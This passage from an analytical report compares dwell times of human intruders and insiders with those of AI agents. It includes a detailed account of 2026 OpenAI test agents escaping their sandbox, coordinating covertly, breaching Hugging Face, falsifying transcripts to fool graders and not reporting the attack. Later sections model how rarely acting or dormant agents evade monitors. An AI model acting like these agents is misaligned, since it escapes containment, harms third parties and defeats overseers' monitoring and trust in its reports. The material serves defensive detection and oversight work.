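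The start of an intrusion is often an estimate. Mandiant counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, so deleted records can make the dwell time look shorter, as they did at the engineering firm. Real organisations lose far more than one old login record. Kutscher says that those keeping records for only 90 days usually do so to save money. Even 360 days of records, which some organisations keep, would not reach back to the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

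Retention also differs between kinds of record. Monitoring software on ordinary computers often keeps its alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keeps the detailed activity behind them for only 7 to 30 days. An investigator may therefore know that a program raised an alert four months ago but have no way to see what it did next. According to Sophos, some firewalls keep their logs for seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. Sophos also found retention problems twice as often as the year before. Mandiant advises organisations to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year.

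When the early records are gone, investigators may find a trace elsewhere, such as an old file on a server. If they don't, they either date the start of the intrusion too late or leave it undated. Sophos excluded cases it could not clarify sufficiently. If long intrusions are harder to reconstruct than short ones, this rule would exclude them more often, though Sophos does not say whether it did.

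Stolen passwords also make dwell time hard to measure. In 42% of its cases, Sophos could establish only that the intruder had used compromised credentials. A thief may have taken the password months before anyone logged in with it. Whether those months count as dwell time depends on how the start of the compromise is defined, and in many cases no surviving record would show when the password was stolen.

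Each company's figures also cover only its own clients. Mandiant's clients are organisations that discovered a serious problem, or heard about one, and could hire a leading firm to investigate it. Changes in what a company sells can alter its statistics too. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempts to misuse business email accounts. It suspects this happened because customers could now hire its investigators by the hour, which added smaller incidents that nobody would have paid to investigate before.

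The figures become less stable when a company divides its cases into smaller groups. Mandiant's median for Japan and the Asia-Pacific region rose from 6 days in 2024 to 15 in 2025, while its median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 27 to 20. Neither change is good evidence of how well organisations in a region defend themselves, because a few espionage cases can shift a regional median considerably.

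Undetected intrusions and lost logs both tend to make dwell times look too short. The client base could bias the figures in either direction. Microsoft's red-team exercises have known start dates, but they measure how long the company takes to detect its own testers, who have no reason to wait a year before acting.

### An example with two groups of intruders

The most serious of these biases is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 intruders break into different organisations on the same day. Half are hasty, with a mean dwell time of 10 days, and half are patient, with a mean of 1,000 days. Within each group, dwell times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of discovery on any given day stays the same however long the intruder has been there. That chance is roughly one in ten for a hasty intruder and one in a thousand for a patient one.

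The share of all intruders still hidden after *t* days is

½ × e^(−*t*/10) + ½ × e^(−*t*/1000).

This falls to one half at about 34 days, which is the true median. The true mean is 505 days, halfway between 10 and 1,000.

After one year, defenders have found practically all of the 500 hasty intruders. The share of patient intruders still hidden is e^(−365/1000), or about 69%, so defenders have found 153 of them and 347 remain. A researcher who collects the cases at that point has 653, and the median case lasted about 10 days.

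| | Hasty | Patient | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True mean, days | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |
| True median, days | 7 | 693 | 34 |
| Found within a year | 500 | 153 | 653 |
| Mean of those found, days | 10 | 171 | 48 |
| Median of those found, days | 7 | 166 | 10 |

The recorded median of 10 days is accurate for the 653 recorded cases but far too low for all 1,000 intruders, more than a third of whom are still inside. The mean is also misleading, since the recorded mean is 48 days and the true one is 505. Waiting for more cases helps only slowly, and after five years the recorded median would have risen to about 23 days.

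The true median of 34 days is not much use either, because few intruders stay hidden for about that long. By day 34, defenders have found about 483 of the hasty intruders and only 17 of the patient ones. The median falls between two groups that behave quite differently, and it would change if their relative sizes changed, even if no intruder behaved differently.

The example exaggerates the bias by having every intruder start on the same day. If both kinds of intruder had been arriving at a steady rate for many years, the intrusions that ended in any one year would include patient ones that began long before, and their median length would be close to the true 34 days. Mandiant's data include some old intrusions, a few of them more than five years old, so the bias in its figures is probably smaller than in the example. The bias is largest for a new kind of intruder, because only the short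 intrusions can have been found so far. Even with a steady flow of intruders, the figures would omit those who leave without ever being noticed.

### Which figure fits a patient adversary?

The 14-day median comes from a mixed group of intruders, many of whom either want to be noticed eventually or do not try very hard to hide. Sophos' three-day figure comes from a group that acts even faster, and IBM's 183-day figure covers accidents as well as attacks.

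The most useful figures available are the 122-day median for espionage and the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM, because those intruders were trying to stay hidden. But both figures cover only intruders who were caught. In the example, the patient intruders found in the first year had a median dwell time of 166 days, while the true median for their group was 693. Restricting the data to intruders who try to stay hidden therefore removes only part of the error, and the espionage figures are more likely to be too low than too high. An organisation that expects a patient human intruder should plan for a stay of many months, quite possibly more than a year, and no dwell-time statistic can give it an upper limit.

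## Whether figures on human intruders and insiders apply to AI agents

*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) treats agents as insiders because a deployed agent does not need to break in. The closest human cases are people whom an organisation deliberately let in and who then worked against it. North Korean IT workers arrive with a hidden purpose, as an agent would if training had given it the wrong aims. Fraudsters and spies may have worked honestly for years first, which makes them more like an agent whose aims change during deployment.

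### Workers with false identities

Kutscher's 122-day median for North Korean IT workers measures much the same thing whether the count starts on the first day of work or with the first covert act, because the workers hold their jobs through deception.

These workers do the job they were hired for. *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026), from Nisos, a company that investigates employment fraud, describes how they pass interviews and then work remotely while local accomplices look after the laptops. It warns that some are among their employers' top performers. Nisos sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in making it sound alarming, but the warning is plausible because someone who wants to keep drawing a salary has good reason to work well. Good work is therefore weak evidence that a worker has no hidden aims, and the same is true of an AI agent.

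Detection can also be quick. CSO Online's *Behavioral XDR and threat intel nab North Korean fake IT worker* (2026) describes a suspected operative who passed a company's security checks and started work on its Salesforce data. The company dismissed the worker within 10 days of hiring. Investigators from LevelBlue SpiderLabs had combined intelligence about known adversaries with behavioural analytics, which compares a person's activity with a normal pattern.

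This case is evidence that automated detection can catch insiders. However, it is only one case, and companies are more likely to publicise successes than failures. The method also relied partly on knowledge of earlier North Korean workers, and operators have no comparable collection of covertly misaligned agents to learn the signs from.

### Employees who commit fraud

There is much more data on occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. In 89% of cases, the perpetrators tried to conceal the fraud.

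Frauds by more senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers, and 23 months for owners and executives. Senior people usually have wider access and fewer colleagues who can question them, which probably explains part of the gap. An agent with broad permissions and little supervision is in a similar position, even if its assigned task is minor.

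Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits found another 15% and management reviews 13%, while no other method, including automated monitoring of transactions, accounted for more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors about a third. Employee tips alone therefore exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds.

When automated monitoring did find fraud, it took a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips and 24 for police notification. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That may overstate the benefit, because monitoring probably catches the frauds that are easiest to notice and leaves the harder ones for the police to find later. Like Mandiant's figures, the survey includes only discovered cases.

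### Spies who stayed for years

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who worked against Soviet intelligence while selling it American secrets. According to the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he joined the FBI in January 1976, began spying in November 1979, and escaped suspicion until late 2000. His dwell time was therefore about 21 years counted from his first covert act, or almost 25 counted from the day he started work.

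He was inactive for about 12 of those 21 years, apart from one failed approach to Russian military intelligence in 1993. He first stopped in 1981, after his wife caught him with a message from the Soviets. He resumed in 1985 and stopped again in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new search for spies. He went back to spying in 1999, so the quiet years after 1991 did not mean that the FBI was secure.

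Sources on the Russian side finally exposed Hanssen. According to the FBI's account, *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case*, the turning point came when the bureau obtained original Russian documents about an American spy. Time's *The FBI Spy* adds that informers supplied a scrap of a plastic bag with two of Hanssen's fingerprints, a recording of a 1986 telephone call, and the KGB's master file on him.

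The FBI had held its own evidence for years in its computer system's search logs. Hanssen had made thousands of searches for material he had no need to see, and had searched for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. But the FBI reviewed these logs only when someone had alleged wrongdoing, a purely alert-driven response. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating.

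The FBI also took no action against Hanssen after two warnings. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed the report. Later, computer specialists discovered that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he needed it to connect a printer, and he faced no consequences. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer.

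Hanssen was exceptional, but long espionage careers are not rare. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and grouped them by when they began.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Caught before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
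| Spied for less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The fall in the last row is weaker evidence of better detection than it seems, although Herbig calls it heartening. Excluding people caught before they passed anything, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% in the earliest group, 42% in the 1980s and 25% in the most recent group. The 1980s figures therefore reflect more failed attempts and do not show that successful spies were being found sooner. The most recent group also includes more leakers and people who broke export laws, and it cannot include anyone who began in 2012, for example, and was still undiscovered when the study ended.

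Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, examined how 139 Americans charged with spying got caught. The FBI intercepted at least 16 who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. It caught them by watching the embassy, not the spies' workplaces. Others were exposed through their private lives. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI after he had spied for about 20 years. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, on a salary of $62,000, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. So many spies made foolish mistakes that Taylor and Snow worried a really careful one might be very difficult to catch.

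### Where operators have the advantage

An operator can record everything an agent does through its tools, whereas most of a human insider's conduct leaves no trace. In 1986 the FBI could not establish which of its staff had known about two Soviet sources whom Hanssen had betrayed, because its document controls were poor. With a complete record of an agent's file access, an operator could answer that question in minutes. But the record has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. Human perpetrators had deleted or withheld electronic files in 17% of the frauds in the ACFE survey.

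The operator may also be able to read the agent's chain of thought. Investigators heard Hanssen's reasons only after his arrest. He said he had stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt, but the reviewers thought the new search for spies was a more likely explanation. An agent's reasoning text can also be incomplete or misleading, but it is written at the time of the act, and the operator can compare it with what the agent did.

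Operators can also rerun an agent on the same task, which they cannot do with an employee. Suppose the retailer's agent has rated a rival product poorly and an investigator suspects it of bias. The investigator can restore the same model and notes, swap the two product names, and repeat the comparison a hundred times. If the poor rating stays with the rival's name, the agent is biased, though the investigator would still have to find out why. The operator must have kept the notes and have access to the same version of the model. The test can also fail if the agent recognises it.

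Investigators have more freedom with an agent than with a person. Taylor and Snow write that US investigators needed a special court's approval for electronic surveillance in spy cases. An operator needs no warrant to inspect its own agent, although the agent's records may contain private information about customers and staff. Mistakes also do less harm. An operator that suspends an innocent agent mainly loses some work, whereas the wrongly suspected CIA officer spent years under investigation.

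Human spies can hide evidence in their private lives. Hanssen left packages for his handlers at secret drop sites and kept cash in a gym bag in his bedroom closet. A deployed agent has no private life and has to work through systems that its operator could monitor, unless it manages to start a rogue deployment elsewhere. The operator therefore has fewer places to search. But it also has fewer chances of a lucky discovery, because some of the best leads against human spies came from their private lives, such as a house the spy could not afford or a former wife who called the FBI.

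### Where agents have the advantage

An agent can produce more work than a person can check. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 logged actions a day. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 42 hours to read one day's records. Complete records are useful only if the operator can search them by machine, but AI reviewers make errors too.

Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an agent. An accounts clerk does much the same work each month, so software can flag the clerk suddenly opening engineering drawings. A general-purpose agent may reconcile invoices in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, and its behaviour can change abruptly when the developer updates the model. Comparing the agent with other copies of the same model gives a steadier baseline, but if all the copies share a hidden aim, the behaviour resulting from it will look normal.

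The biggest difference may be that AI agents have no human colleagues beside them to notice warning signs. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. People who sit near a fraudster may notice that he has become secretive, or that he never lets anyone else handle a certain account. An agent's users may see only the finished work. Other agents might see more, but an operator can't assume that they would recognise misconduct or report it.

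Some tips would still arrive. If the retailer's agent diverted payments, the suppliers would complain, as customers and vendors do in fraud cases. Users also report agents' bad behaviour, but they would have little to complain about if an agent copied documents without disturbing anyone's work.

Temporarily giving an agent's work to a different model can partly substitute for the scrutiny of colleagues. Refusal to take holidays is among the red flags that ACFE associates with especially large losses, and one reason for the refusal is that a stand-in might discover the fraud. An operator can replace an agent for a week at any time. If supplier payments suddenly follow a different pattern, the operator should find out why. The stand-in should come from another developer, since two closely related models might share the same fault.

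### Are agents as fast as vendors claim?

*Machine Speed is a lie*, by MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that security vendors' frequent warnings about AI letting attackers move at "machine speed" are mostly marketing. Automated attacks are decades old, and language models are slow compared with ordinary code. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. A leading language model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to process attack data as long as the article.

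Human attackers were already speeding up before generative AI was widely available. By 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account, according to CrowdStrike figures that the article cites. MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI caused the speedup, and says most criminals have no reason to adopt it because their existing methods work well and cost less.

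The article supports this with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took full control of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. MalwareTech estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human attackers. The result is out of date as a measure of AI capability, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July.

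The argument about cost also applies poorly to misaligned agents. A criminal has to choose between paying for an AI model and paying people, whereas a misaligned agent is already running at its operator's expense. The slowness of language models doesn't limit everything an agent does either, because the agent can write an ordinary program to do the repetitive work.

But the sceptics are right that speed is a poor guide to how long an agent could stay hidden, because working faster does not make a patient agent's rare acts harder to find. Speed matters more after an alert. MalwareTech points out that organisations can take days to contain an intruder after an alert because the analysts who spot the intruder often lack the authority to lock accounts. A human attacker can already act faster than that, and so could a slow agent. The remedy, which does not require AI, is to limit access in advance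 and decide who may suspend an agent.

### Which findings carry over

The main lesson of the human cases is that alerts about insiders' work expose only a minority of the insiders we know about. The fraud data support this strongly, and the espionage cases less uniformly, because surveillance of embassies caught many would-be spies at the start. The underlying reason is that a rule that looks for unauthorised activity will miss harm done through authorised access, which is equally true for agents. The percentages do not carry over, however. Operators can monitor an agent far more closely than employers can their staff, so alerts might expose a larger share of misaligned agents.

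Other people usually exposed the human insiders, but few people are in a position to notice a change in an agent. An operator that relies on alerts would therefore be worse off than an employer that did the same, because it would get fewer tips about activity its alerts missed. This makes the case for deliberate searches stronger than it would be from the human statistics alone.

Hanssen's case also offers two practical warnings that apply to AI agents. Records protect an organisation only if someone examines them before anyone is accused. Investigators should also keep their plans away from the systems they are investigating. Hanssen found the FBI's search for him in the bureau's case files, and an agent that can read a company's internal documents might do the same.

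The figures of 122 days, 12 months and 21 years can't be applied directly to AI agents, because they all depend on how human insiders behave and how other people come to suspect them. Full records and frequent searches could make an agent's dwell time much shorter than any of these. The lack of colleagues and the difficulty of defining normal behaviour could make it longer, and nobody has measured the net effect.

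A day undetected can also mean much more or much less exposure for an agent than for a person, so the number of covert acts before detection is as important as the number of days. The frauds in the ACFE survey typically cost their victims $9,400 a month. An agent that can do weeks of human work in a day might do as much damage as a human fraudster does in a year, in far less time. An agent that acts once a month may leave fewer traces in a year than a busy agent leaves in an afternoon.

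Existing tests do not provide the missing figure either. Chu surveyed 116 papers on AI agent security published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over many sessions or stay dormant until triggered. Developers therefore have no standard way to tell whether they are getting better at catching a slow, careful agent.

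## The OpenAI agents of 2026 and how long they went unrecognised

One real incident involving AI agents is documented precisely enough to calculate several dwell times. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a table of events timed to the minute, and three outside investigators published their own findings the same day.

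The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they turned it into a message board and later a route to the internet.

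### From a stray file to a breach

The dates below come from OpenAI's report. A dash means that the report mentions nobody at OpenAI noticing anything at that point.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote an unexpected file to the package service | – |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
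| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the internal network | A security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | The outage and signs of a break-in; staff opened a security incident |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
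| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security alert, after which staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | Evidence that linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach |

An agent in a training run left the first message, a note asking other agents to upload a protein database file that it needed but had no way to obtain. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. Four days before the first message, another agent with an impossible task had tried to get online through the package service and failed.

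After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were online again minutes after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, when the first board was already in use. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, so the rebuild removed their old notes but not the model's learned tendency to write them.

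### Four ways to count the days

All the figures here start from an unauthorised act, since OpenAI was testing these agents and had not deployed them.

| Start | Stop | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, first unexpected file | 19 July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests | 90 days |
| 12 May, first message between agents | 19 July | 68 days |
| 8 July, renewed activity after the rebuild | 19 July | 11 days |
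| 11 July, first access to Hugging Face's internal data | 13 July, last recorded action | About 2½ days |

The 90-day figure starts from a weak sign, because an agent can write a stray file without any unwanted aim. OpenAI calls that file the first known case, so there may have been earlier ones. The 11-day figure treats the events of July as a new incident. This makes OpenAI's detection look faster than it was, because the research model had trained while the first board was running. The 68-day figure is the most useful of the three for the OpenAI case, because it starts when agents first tried to cooperate without authorisation.

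The last row measures how long the intruders were inside Hugging Face, which is little indication of how well OpenAI was monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* also puts it at about two and a half days. The final recorded action came after Hugging Face had cut off network access, so Hugging Face must have detected the intrusion in somewhat less time than that.

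The end date is also open to dispute. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. If that counts as detection, the dwell time was 46 days from the first message. If the internal team's observation in late May counts, it was about 14 days. But neither date marks detection in the sense used so far, because nobody with the authority to stop the tests seems to have concluded at either point that the agents were dangerous. OpenAI ended the activity nearly ten weeks after the first message.

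The 68 days spanned a succession of agents, none of which hid for the whole period. Individual runs ended, and new agents took up the practice from notes left by earlier ones or because their training had encouraged it. A defender who examined each run separately would have seen a series of short episodes, so when agents share storage, it makes sense to measure the dwell time of both the activity and each agent.

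### How OpenAI made the connection

The alert of 19 July came from unusual account activity inside OpenAI, where agents were attacking the company's own systems, and not from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to that breach. Its report mentions no alert between 8 and 18 July, when the agents got back online and carried out the breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again to get the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

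OpenAI therefore depended on the victim to work out what its agents had done. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might not have learned of its part in the breach until Hugging Face traced the server name.

The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of a machine underlying their test environment and read 956 stored secrets. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

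### How Hugging Face found the intruders

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data. It found the compromise when this system connected several signals. In Mandiant's terms, this was an internal discovery.

There was plenty of activity to notice. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, a period that includes two days of preparation on other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

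Even so, the attack went on through the weekend. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that the early probes were each too minor to pass on to a person. Accounts of the later failure differ. Noze says several tools produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their priority during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the software did combine them but failed to alert the on-call team. Either way, the warning was slow to reach a person who could act. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

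The agents' dwell time of two and a half days is close to Sophos' three-day median for human intruders, so Hugging Face was not unusually slow. But the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, and they had enough time to take credentials and private source code.

### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the breach. The first came in late May, when a team saw the message board. OpenAI's report does not name the team or say whom it told. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken over the package service at administrator level. They closed it down that day, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still did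 not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although others in the company had known about the board for about 40 days.

The main problems, then, were interpretation and communication. The alert of 27 June resembles the one that the analyst at the invented engineering firm closed too early, except that OpenAI's staff did investigate and still let the activity continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so staff could easily explain a network scan as part of the test. The same scan would look much stranger from an agent that pays a retailer's suppliers, so OpenAI's delay may be longer than the delay for equally obvious behaviour in a normal deployment.

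OpenAI gives a different reason: the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it could take specialists from several teams. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop a test, or never heard what the other team had seen in May.

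According to a New York Times summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had emailed top executives months earlier with worries that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who are not named, say that no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning itself is well supported. The exchange also suggests that weak monitoring was partly a choice, which better communication between teams would not have corrected.

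A threat hunt might have helped on 27 June. The responders knew that agents were leaving messages, and could have asked how long this had been going on and what else the agents had done with the service. The older messages were probably still in storage. By searching for them, the responders could have learned that the activity was more than six weeks old and had already given agents access to the internet. It would then have been much harder to treat the activity as a quirk of one test.

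### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack.

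Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Yet none of them reported it to OpenAI's staff, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Colleagues' tips exposed many of the human frauds, but OpenAI received no such tips from the 1,200 agents.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, often on tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the solutions, according to its forensic summary (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues disagree. They report that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but believed that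 an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never applied such a check. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported, because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not.

The same belief led agents to tamper with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, agents had falsified a tool call, so the transcript did not match what had happened. All the cases found were small and obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' finding, because the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. The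 two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither makes this clear. A hunter should assume that an agent's transcript may be wrong in places, and compare it with network or account records that the agent cannot reach.

The investigation had limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say the report discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the May signals or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the history of missed warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

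### Conspicuous agents and patient ones

Most of what these agents did is better described as cheating than as covert misalignment, and they were not patient. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and says their chain of thought was very explicit about deceiving the automated graders. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that whenever agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they meant to fool the scorer.

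Some of the agents, though, went further than ordinary cheats and ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a good score, because the results would help the others. They were working on a project that outlasted their own runs, so investigators who looked only for agents pursuing their own score would have misunderstood them.

The agents filled a company service with messages and crashed it, and they wrote out their plans in text that OpenAI could store and read. Even so, OpenAI took 68 days from the first message to stop them for good. An agent that sent no messages, broke nothing and acted once a month would have given the company far fewer chances to notice.

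But the figure is not a minimum for patient agents in ordinary use. OpenAI monitored these tests less closely than it monitors agents in its products. In preliminary experiments, a review system it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. A company that reads its agents' reasoning and investigates what it finds might catch even a careful agent sooner. The case is good evidence that an organisation can overlook obvious misconduct for months, but much weaker evidence of how long a careful agent would go undetected.

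Other developers also missed incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said, after OpenAI's disclosure, that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. Sabin reports a similar admission by Meta. Companies' records may therefore contain evidence of other such incidents that no one has noticed yet.

### Changes to alerting and escalation

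OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring uses software to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before the incident, it focused mainly on staff use of coding agents. The company is now extending it to training and testing, and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. The company also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

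OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is probably the most important change, because the test on 27 June went on when nobody saw a need to stop it, and under the new rule uncertainty is a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

A new escalation plan will list the behaviours that staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and say which teams must take part and who may halt the work. The reporting list addresses what went wrong in May, when one team saw the message board but the leaders of incident response did not hear about it. OpenAI is also adding decoys.

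OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the alert would have come no later than the early hours of 10 July, about two days after the renewed activity began. If staff had then acted correctly, the dwell time would have been about two days instead of 11. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly.

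However, this judgement is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI made it about an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to get better at recognising that kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor would have raised an alert in May, when there was much less to see, and it gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every tenth innocent run would have caught these agents too, but under the new rule it would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and staff would soon be under pressure to dismiss its alerts.

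## Estimating how long a patient agent could go undetected

Nobody has measured the dwell time of a covertly misaligned agent, but a simple model can show what it depends on. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so the results show how dwell time responds to better monitoring or more frequent hunts and are not forecasts.

### Alerts alone

Suppose the retailer practises alert-driven response. Starting 10 days after deployment, its agent commits a revealing act every 10 days, meaning a covert act that leaves a trace a monitor could flag. Each act has a 5% chance of leading to detection.

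That 5% has to cover the whole process, from the monitor flagging an act to a person recognising what the flag means. For example, the monitor might flag 40% of such acts, an automatic filter might pass half of those flags to a person, and the person might recognise a quarter of the flags they receive. The overall chance of detection is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%. An operator that quoted only the monitor's 40% would overstate that chance eightfold.

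The chance that the agent is still undetected after *n* acts is 0.95ⁿ. Catching it takes 1/0.05 = 20 acts on average, so the mean dwell time is 200 days from deployment. The median is 140 days, because 0.95ⁿ first drops below one half at the fourteenth act. Both figures are 10 days shorter when measured from the first covert act. About 16% of such agents would still be undetected after a year.

In general, the mean is the number of days between acts divided by the chance of catching each one. Halving the rate of acts doubles both figures, to 400 and 280 days. An agent that acted every 100 days would go undetected for 2,000 days on average, or about five and a half years. A dormant agent commits no revealing acts, so alerts never catch it. Rare action is a realistic assumption, since *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some leading models can hold a chosen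 action to a very low rate.

The model also assumes that every agent is equally easy to catch. Suppose the monitor catches 9% of acts by half of all misaligned agents and 1% of acts by the other half. The average catch rate is still 5%, but the mean dwell time is 111 days for the first half and 1,000 days for the second, or 556 days overall. An operator that tests its monitor on staged attacks and looks only at the average catch rate will therefore tend to expect detection too soon.

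Mean dwell time also doubles, to 400 days, if staff conclude that something is wrong only after catching two acts. Requiring more evidence can also increase false alarms. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models human insiders who come across decoys, and compares designs that meet the same target for catching malicious insiders. In one comparison, the chance of wrongly flagging a benign insider was 14% when the rule required two decoy interactions and 22% when it required three. A stricter rule can require more decoys or longer monitoring to meet the target, which gives benign insiders more chances to trigger it.

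### Regular hunts

Now suppose the retailer also hunts through its records every *T* days, with or without an alert. Each hunt has a sensitivity of *s*, and its chance of success does not depend on earlier hunts. Dwell time here runs from the first covert act.

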